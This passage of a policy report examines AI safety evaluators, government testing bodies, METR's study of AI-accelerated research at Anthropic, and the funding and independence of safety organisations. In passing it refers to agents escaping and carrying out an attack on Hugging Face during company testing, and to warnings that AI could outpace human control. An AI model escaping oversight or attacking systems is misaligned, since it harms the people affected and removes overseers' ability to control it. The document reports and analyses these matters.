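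CAISI's testing agreements are between the government and developers. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed new ones in May 2026, joining OpenAI and Anthropic. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* explains that developers often provide models with safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can see what the models are capable of. Non-profits can instead take part through a consortium that CAISI's predecessor set up in 2024 with more than 200 companies, universities and other organisations. Members can contribute to guidelines and measurement methods, but they do not get to test the models.

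By November, outsiders could see very little of what CAISI did with such help. The government had renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) describes a tiny body with no permanent leader that had stopped publishing its research. Its officials had also been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). One of CAISI's partners, the company Scale, did publish a test in October of the risks AI models pose in chemistry (FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISI partnership* (2026)). But a group that gives CAISI a method may never learn whether officials used it.

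The AI Office buys in expertise for a law it already enforces, as with METR's contract on loss-of-control risks. Other work involves legal interpretation. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, published on 28 October 2026, examines the Code's Commitment 8, which requires developers to decide who is responsible for managing systemic risk. It analyses four roles: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the system works. For example, the manager who runs a model project might own its risks, while internal auditors provide the assurance.

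The study draws on the Code's wording and purpose, and on practice in other safety-critical industries, and ends with a detailed checklist. A developer can ignore the checklist without breaking the law, but it could still affect enforcement if AI Office staff use it to judge whether a company has met the commitment. There is no public evidence yet that staff have used it this way.

### Mapping company practice onto the EU Code

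During the drafting of the Code, companies objected that some of its measures were impractical. In *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice*, Stelling, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared the measures in the third draft's 16 safety and security commitments with practices described in the public documents of more than a dozen companies, including safety frameworks and reports on individual models. For most of the measures, they found relevant passages from at least five companies.

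Stelling and colleagues meant the mapping to inform the discussion between regulators and developers, and said they were not judging legal compliance. The mapping does not show that a company kept its promises or would have satisfied the Code.

There is no good public evidence that the mapping changed the final text. The final chapter builds on familiar company practices, such as publishing a safety framework, but so did the third draft, which the researchers analysed. Oxford's page for the report is dated 11 July 2025, the day after the Code came out, so the drafters could have used the mapping only if they saw an earlier version. This is plausible because the third draft had been public since March.

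A researcher could check whether measures with many precedents were kept more often than measures with few. She would have to match them to the final chapter by content, because it has only ten commitments. Even a clear pattern could have a simpler explanation, since companies probably objected least to things they were already doing. To show that the mapping influenced the final text, she would need evidence such as a drafter's note that cites it.

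This kind of work can also help companies resist stricter rules. If a list shows that five developers have already adopted a measure, a sixth will struggle to call it impossible. But the same list makes a measure that no developer has adopted look unreasonable, even if it addresses a serious risk. Rights groups faced this problem over discrimination in 2025.

### AISI's letter to the prime minister

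AISI's letter reached a decision-maker much faster. AISI's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), signed the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, which is four pages long and dated Sunday 29 November 2026, according to AISI's official page (AI Security Institute, 2026). Burnham quoted it to the Liaison Committee the next day, and AISI published it that afternoon at his request.

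They made three main points, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*:

- AI companies increasingly use AI to build their next models, so recursive self-improvement "has come a lot closer in recent months".
- AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, though the directors were "highly uncertain" about this.
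- Current safety techniques have significant limitations, and there is no reliable evidence that they will be adequate for much more capable systems.

ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* links the warning to AISI's measurements of cyber tasks. AISI had found that the length of task a model could complete alone was doubling every eight months, or growing about 2.8-fold a year. By February 2026 the doubling time had fallen below five months, which is more than fivefold growth a year, and the strongest later models were improving faster still. These figures are good evidence that one important capability is growing quickly, but weaker evidence for the directors' main worry, because they do not measure how fast oversight is improving.

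10 Downing Street announced, alongside the AI Cabinet Committee and the plan for the G20, that AISI will offer its expertise to other countries and publish details of new international standards before the G20 meeting in Miami. The government will also amend the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to commit itself to reviewing whether the bill should cover government services. None of this gives developers a new legal duty.

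Burnham cited the letter as the basis for his warning, so AISI clearly influenced what he told MPs. Whether the letter caused the policies is much less clear. Burnham had promised a G20 plan in September, and by the letter's date he had already spoken to AISI and to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The letter probably put advice he had already heard into a form he could show to Parliament. The release also mentions £500 million for AI testing and cyber defence, but that money came from the October Budget. The reviews of government cyber defences followed the attack on the Department for Work and Pensions.

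An earlier AISI finding also led to a warning rather than a rule. In April, AISI reported that Anthropic's Mythos had an unprecedented ability to carry out cyberattacks. Ministers responded within days with an open letter asking company boards to make cybersecurity a priority, according to Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*. The letter, *AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026), was addressed to businesses that might be attacked, not to AI developers.

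These cases show that technical evidence can quickly change what ministers say, but not that an outside organisation could have the same effect. AISI's directors work for the government, can brief the prime minister and have tested models that the public has never used. A non-profit with identical findings would need an official to take them up. Outside research may have influenced AISI's view, since METR had published a study of the same subject less than four weeks earlier, but neither press account of the letter mentions it.

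Even MPs have had trouble reaching AISI. In a letter published by Parliament, the Commons business committee told de Zoete on 7 September that it had asked to meet the institute in July but received no confirmation until that week.

### Investigations after the summer's incidents

Fortune reported on 26 August that METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, had published independent reports on the Hugging Face attack. The reports gave officials an account of the agents' behaviour that did not come only from OpenAI. If the reports influenced legislators, proposals should have changed after publication in ways that the companies' own disclosures cannot explain.

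Some of the political reaction came too early. Obernolte and Trahan had introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. In Britain, ITPro's *Reports* had already quoted Kanishka Narayan on 4 August as open, if it proved necessary, to a law requiring companies to test models before release.

More proposals followed in September, but they relied mainly on the fact that the incidents had happened. For example, in another letter published by UK Parliament, a select committee asked the government whether companies' voluntary commitments were still sufficient after the Hugging Face attack, which it could have asked after reading the news. Alex Sobel also introduced a private member's bill to prohibit superintelligent AI, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*. ControlAI had wanted a prohibition long before the summer, but it is unclear whether Sobel used the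 group's draft. The bill had no government backing and was unlikely to pass.

METR may have had more effect on proposals about recursive self-improvement. From 12 August to 29 October, its researchers examined internal data at Anthropic and interviewed staff to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that this study was separate from the investigation of the summer's incidents. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed most of the speed-up to AI.

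METR published the study on 5 November. Two weeks later, Trahan announced disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement, which her July bill had lacked. The day before her announcement, California's report had proposed quarterly figures on automated AI research. The study could have had some influence on Trahan's revision, but less on the 85-page California report, which was probably almost finished when the study came out.

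Legislators had also heard about the problem from Anthropic. Days before METR's study came out, the company disclosed in a stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically faster progress due to AI, according to Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*. METR added an independent estimate, which is useful because investors and legislators might otherwise dismiss such statements as advertising. No public document shows that Trahan or her staff relied on METR's estimate.

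### Evaluators who need permission

Evaluators can usually test a frontier model only if its developer lets them, so an evaluator that wants to be invited back has a reason to soften its findings. A company can also cite an outside study as proof of its good faith, whatever the study found, and officials may then overestimate how thoroughly the company's safety practices have been checked.

Even AISI cannot count on access to new models, because access depends on the US government as well as the developers. In September the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute. The government replied that AISI was still working closely with Anthropic and had just tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI 'risks'*. Later that month, the White House was reported to have asked developers to keep new models from AISI until US agencies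 had reviewed them. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that access returned after 17 days.

METR's study of Anthropic had a different weakness, which was that Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published report. It removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful for its conclusions, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR acknowledged that the public had to trust its judgement more than was ideal. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to check. He said in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the details were commercially sensitive and could have helped other developers go faster.

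The second reason has some merit, because if METR is right that faster AI research is dangerous, publishing instructions for it would be counterproductive. But that doesn't justify withholding the evidence from a regulator bound by confidentiality. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in secrecy.

METR answers the charge of softness first by pointing out that it relies on donations and takes no payment for its work, though companies give it free access to models and credits to run them, which it also uses for its own research and engineering (Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). METR also says that it could freely publish its overall conclusions about risk and disclose where they depended on information that Anthropic had removed, according to a German translation of its statement in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet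 immer schneller voran*. There would have been no outside estimate without Anthropic's consent.

METR's staff seem to have spoken freely. Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, which went further than the company's filing. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, adds that METR's team had not expected a substantial speed-up, so they were not simply confirming what they already believed.

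Still, the study is a fairly easy test of independence, because Anthropic's chief executive had called for a slowdown in September and McCandlish said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. A case in which an evaluator finds a company's next product too dangerous to release would reveal more.

### Embedded evaluators and mandatory access

In September 2026 Anthropic promised to let third-party evaluators work inside the company, and the news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman had pledged the same for OpenAI. McCandlish said METR's study had begun well before this commitment and was separate from it, but showed why evaluators were a good idea.

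An embedded evaluator could see problems that a test shortly before release would miss. The summer's incidents happened during the companies' own testing, and METR's estimate depended partly on models that Anthropic had not released. Someone inside the company could notice a change in how it trained or used an unreleased model and ask about it at once. But the evaluator would still be there by the company's invitation, so the company could choose an agreeable evaluator or end the arrangement after a damaging report. Close daily contact with staff could also make it harder for the evaluator to criticise the company.

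The AI Office already has a legal right of access to models. With such a right, evaluators could publish an unwelcome finding without losing their next chance to test a model. The law would still need to settle who chooses the evaluators, who sees the unredacted results and what happens if they find a serious danger. Non-profits would benefit only if the law explicitly included them, because a right for government testers does not automatically extend to METR or Apollo Research.

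Mandatory access would also make the choice of regulator more important. An evaluator that no longer needs a developer's goodwill might instead need a government licence or contract, and could hesitate to publish findings that embarrass ministers. CAISI's silence in November shows that government testing does not always inform the public. In Britain, a legal right of access might have forced American companies to choose between the White House's request and British law during those 17 days. They could have complied with both by delaying their British releases, but AISI would still have had to wait for the models.

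## Who funds safety organisations, and how independent are they?

Evaluators depend on developers for access to models, and most safety organisations depend on a few rich donors. The largest donor is Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, who gives through a foundation called Good Ventures. Coefficient Giving, known until recently as Open Philanthropy, recommends most of the foundation's grants. Another, Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, gives largely through the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

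Both men were also early investors in Anthropic, according to the online forum discussion *These investors were Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried*. One commenter asked whether the safety work funded by one investor, apparently Tallinn, had made up for what the companies went on to develop. The investor agreed that the question was open and said the fund's debates often returned to whether a grant does good or harm.

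AI companies and their staff are a third source of funding. Anthropic backs Public First, and Hashim and Irwin report that OpenAI and Anthropic employees have also helped fund the safety side's election spending. Their share of the funding will probably grow. According to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company*, Anthropic's stock-market listing on 19 November 2026 valued it at about $1.5 trillion, so employees who own stock have far more to give away.

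The mix varies a lot between organisations:

- The Future of Life Institute, which works in Washington and Brussels, received cryptocurrency worth about $665 million from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, in 2021. Few groups in the field have been as free of the need to raise money since.
- METR's donations included about $17 million in 2024 through the Audacious Project, which pools money from large donors.
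- The Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London has had grants from Tallinn through the Survival and Flourishing Fund.
- Encode's founder, Sneha Revanur, said in 2023 that most of its money came from the philanthropies of Pierre Omidyar, the founder of eBay, according to the Washington Examiner's *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left* (2026). Recent tax filings list further grants from funders linked to him.
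- The Secure AI Project does not disclose its donors.

### What the registers leave out

| Record | What a non-profit has to publish | What stays hidden |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US tax return (Form 990) | Yearly income, spending, grants and top salaries | Most donors' names |
| US federal lobbying report | Quarterly lobbying costs, the issues, and the chambers and agencies contacted | Which officials it met and what it asked for |
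| EU Transparency Register | Total budget, and any donor who gave more than €10,000 and over 10% of the budget | How much of the budget went on lobbying |
| UK lobbying register | Nothing, unless it lobbies ministers or top officials for paying clients | In-house lobbying, all spending, and contact with backbench MPs |

In the United States, private foundations must list the grants they make, so a researcher can sometimes identify a group's donors from the foundations' tax returns. This method doesn't identify individuals who give directly. Returns are also published late, so a gift made in January 2026 may not appear in a group's published income until November 2027.

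The British register is the least useful of the four. ControlAI could run its whole briefing campaign without appearing in it, and Google's in-house lobbyists are also exempt. British charities publish accounts but generally don't have to name their donors.

In the EU's lobbying register, companies report what they spend on lobbying, while non-profits report their whole budget. If a company and a non-profit each spend €100,000 on lobbying, and the non-profit spends another €900,000 on research, the register will show €100,000 for the company and €1 million for the non-profit. In October 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl estimated that the digital industry spends €151 million a year on EU lobbying, but nobody can calculate a comparable figure for safety groups from the register.

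US federal lobbying reports are easier to compare because all filers report the same kind of cost. OpenAI reported $1.76 million for 2024 and Meta more than $24 million, though Meta's total also covers issues such as privacy and tax. State figures come from separate registers. In Nebraska, Encode and the Secure AI Project together spent nearly $50,000 on lobbying between January and mid-March 2026, which the Washington Examiner calls considerable for a single state. In election spending, by contrast, the safety side has roughly matched the industry.

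### Does concentrated money narrow the debate?

If one foundation provides much of a field's money, its preferences affect which groups exist. For example, a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy wrote in "lukeprog's quick takes" on the Effective Altruism Forum that Good Ventures did not consider itself the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre AI policy advocacy. He added that the boundaries were fuzzy, that Open Philanthropy regularly recommended such projects to other donors, and that his team was short of promising projects, not money.

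His reply is only partly reassuring. People are less likely to start a conservative AI safety group if they know that the field's largest donor may turn them down, so the funder's preferences could themselves cause a shortage of projects. But a would-be founder could also have asked Tallinn or another donor for money, and the September 2026 letter to the Senate shows that conservative groups such as the Institute for Family Studies have joined the debate anyway.

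Funding fellows who work inside government raises a more direct concern. Politico reported in October 2023 that Open Philanthropy was funding fellows through the Horizon Institute for Public Service to work on AI in congressional offices and federal agencies. Critics feared that the fellows would steer officials towards catastrophic risks and away from harms such as discrimination. Horizon says that the host offices choose the fellows and direct their work.

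The reporting is good evidence of access, since a fellow in a senator's office sees drafts that an outside group doesn't. It doesn't establish influence, because the offices that took AI fellows may have been the ones that already cared about AI. Researchers could test for this by comparing the bills later sponsored by offices that hosted a fellow with those sponsored by offices that wanted one but didn't get a match.

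Staff also move between funders, companies and government. Nick Beckstead, who leads the Secure AI Project, spent seven years at Open Philanthropy. *Claude's cultish creators see AI doom* (Wilcox, 2026), a hostile opinion column, lists Tarun Chhabra and Elizabeth Kelly among the former Biden administration officials Anthropic has hired. Kelly had run CAISI's predecessor. Those two moves may give Anthropic useful knowledge of government, but they are weak evidence about safety organisations. People can also lose government jobs over ties to Anthropic, as seems to have happened to Collin Burns at CAISI.

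Wilcox makes a similar complaint about the press. Moskovitz helps to fund the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which has placed fellows at newspapers including the Guardian and offers grants of $50,000 to $500,000 or more. Tarbell also publishes Transformer, where Hashim and Irwin write. This funding is worth disclosing, but it is not evidence that anyone changed a story.

### Undisclosed donors in Republican-led states

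The Washington Examiner, a conservative publication, reported in April 2026 that Encode and the Secure AI Project had run coordinated campaigns in Nebraska, Tennessee and Utah. In each state they registered lobbyists before a Republican introduced a bill they supported. In Nebraska they hired the same firm within days of each other. Encode also gave $10,000 to Doug Fiefia's campaign in January, days before he introduced his AI bill in Utah, and later paid for a poll and a mass texting campaign for the bill.

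The shared firm is fairly strong evidence of coordination, which is common among groups that want the same bill. The timing is weaker evidence than the article suggests. Lobbyists normally have to register before they start work, and the Nebraska and Utah legislatures open their sessions in January, so registrations and new bills would cluster then anyway. The $10,000 could have bought goodwill, or it could have rewarded a legislator who had already decided to introduce the bill.

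The Secure AI Project replied that it was proud to support legislators of both parties, that the public overwhelmingly wanted guardrails on AI, and that this was probably why so many officials approached it. In its reply, it did not explain why it keeps its donors secret. Encode's co-executive director, Adam Billen, called his organisation nonpartisan.

An organisation can have a respectable reason to keep its donors' names private. In 2021 the US Supreme Court struck down California's requirement that charities give the state lists of their major donors, partly because disclosure can deter people from giving. A donor who works at an AI company might well want privacy. But the Secure AI Project wants AI companies to submit to outside audits, and a Nebraska legislator cannot check whether a rival developer's staff are funding the group's support for a bill.

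### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains so much influence over its regulation that the rules serve private interests at the public's expense. The most useful study of how this could work in AI policy is *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), based on interviews with 17 experts on US AI policy. They most often named these channels of influence:

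| Channel | Interviews | How it works |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Companies affect which problems officials think about |
| Advocacy | 13 | Companies lobby for or against particular rules |
| Academic capture | 10 | Researchers depend on companies for money, data or computing |
| Information management | 9 | Companies control what outsiders learn |
| Cultural capture through status | 7 | Officials defer to people they admire |
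| Media capture | 7 | Companies influence news coverage |

The interviews record what experts believed, not what happened in particular decisions, and they took place before the state laws and the summer's escapes. They are useful mainly because most of these channels can work without a bribe or even a meeting. A company that removes the evidence from an outside evaluator's report, as Anthropic did with METR's, is managing information even if it has good reasons.

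The experts were mostly concerned that capture would lead to weak regulation, no regulation, or rules that overemphasise some goals. The popular accusation against Anthropic, by contrast, made by Wilcox among others, is that it promotes fear so that strict rules will hold back its competitors.

Alexander (2026) argues in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* that AI companies didn't invent the danger, because their leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies and unaffiliated experts are just as worried. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which over half put the chance of extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment at 10% or more. This is a good argument, but it doesn't rule out capture, because a company can sincerely believe in a risk and still push for the version of a rule that suits it best.

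### The "MisAnthropic Statement"

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety and a coalition of scientists, lawyers and technologists accused the company of using "safety branding" to win over investors, employees and the public. Their text, *The MisAnthropic Statement*, concludes that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". At least 80 people had signed it by that day, according to The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026). The signatories included the heads of the Future of Life Institute, ControlAI, CeSIA and PauseAI.

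Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, sets out the Center's three charges:

- Anthropic warns about recursive self-improvement while presenting it to investors as an advantage.
- In February it dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally.
- It lobbied to weaken AI safety bills.

The first two claims are well supported. Anthropic's filing described a "virtuous cycle" in which each Claude model helps build the next, as Mint notes, and the company did remove the pledge from its safety policy. Its lobbying record is more mixed. In 2024 Anthropic asked for amendments that weakened SB 1047, then told Governor Newsom that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. It endorsed SB 53 a year later.

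Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center, said that numerous other safety groups agreed privately but felt unable to sign "without risking relationships or future funding" (quoted in Dellinger, 2026, *The Accelerationists Are Trying to Stop Anthropic*). In his view, Anthropic has "almost, but not entirely, captured the ecosystem meant to hold it accountable".

A safety group might worry about its relationship with Anthropic because the company's employees are potential donors and evaluators need access to its models. The Blaze's *Anthropic entrusts its AI oversight to globalist cronies* (2026), a partisan article that relies on the New York Post, also points to personal ties. Holden Karnofsky, a founder of Open Philanthropy, works at Anthropic and is married to Daniela Amodei, the sister of its chief executive, Dario Amodei. METR grew out of the Alignment Research Center under Paul Christiano,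 who once shared a house with Dario Amodei.

But Hendrycks named none of the groups, so nobody can ask them. Some may have disliked the wording and told him they agreed only to be polite. Dellinger reports that Nathan Lambert, an advocate of open-weight models who does not run a safety group, told his followers that he thought Anthropic was "power seeking" but found the text too strong. Others may have objected to some of the other signatories. Guillaume Verdon, who wants AI to advance as fast as possible, signed because he feared that Anthropic would impose safety requirements on everyone else, which is nearly the opposite of what most safety groups fear. Hendrycks has a possible conflict of interest too, because he has advised Anthropic's rival xAI.

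A missing signature is also weak evidence that an organisation stayed silent. No one from Encode is on the published list, but Encode's Nathan Calvin had already publicly criticised Anthropic over its draft federal bill. METR isn't on the list either, but two weeks earlier it had published a study that provided some of the best evidence for the Statement's claims about self-improvement.

Anthropic did not immediately respond to The National, but Amodei had replied at length to Calvin. Thezvi's post *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* says Amodei pointed to the company's support for SB 53 and for chip export controls, its delay of Mythos, its dispute with the Pentagon, and its refusal to sell to Chinese-owned companies. Thezvi accepts that these decisions cost Anthropic a good deal. They are evidence that the company sometimes puts safety ahead of revenue, but they don't address Hendrycks's point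 about the groups meant to watch it.

Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said Congress should override state safety laws only with a very strong federal standard, and promised to revise the preemption language in the company's draft bill. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, thezvi thought the draft fell well short of such a standard. Anthropic did change its position a little in response to criticism, some of it from the ecosystem that Hendrycks considers nearly captured.

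### Has a funder changed a group's position?

No public document shows a safety organisation changing a policy position because a funder asked it to. Hendrycks's claim comes closest, but it is second-hand and concerns whether groups would sign a statement, not which rules they support. The forum post *Which side of the AI safety community are you in* gives a similar account of one person at a leading AI company, who reportedly would have signed a 2025 statement on superintelligence but feared the effect on his career. That person is also anonymous, and the pressure came from an employer, not a funder.

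Brad Carson, co-founder of Public First, which Anthropic has funded, holds a view of preemption close to Anthropic's. The funding could explain the similarity, but Anthropic may also have chosen Public First because they already agreed, as donors usually do. To tell which explanation is right, a researcher would need a record of Carson's position before the first donation, or correspondence in which Anthropic asked for a change.

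Several groups have acted against their donors' apparent interests. Tallinn co-founded the Future of Life Institute and has long supported the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns of extinction from AI. Leaders of both signed in opposition to a company in which he was an early investor. The Center for AI Safety received several million dollars from Open Philanthropy in 2022 and 2023.

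These cases count against the simple theory that donors with a stake in Anthropic can buy silence about it. They are weaker evidence about small groups that depend on each new grant, which have more to lose than the Future of Life Institute and leave fewer traces when they decide not to speak. If a funder does influence such a group, the most likely sign is a report the group never wrote or a grant it never applied for, and no register in Brussels, Washington or London records either.
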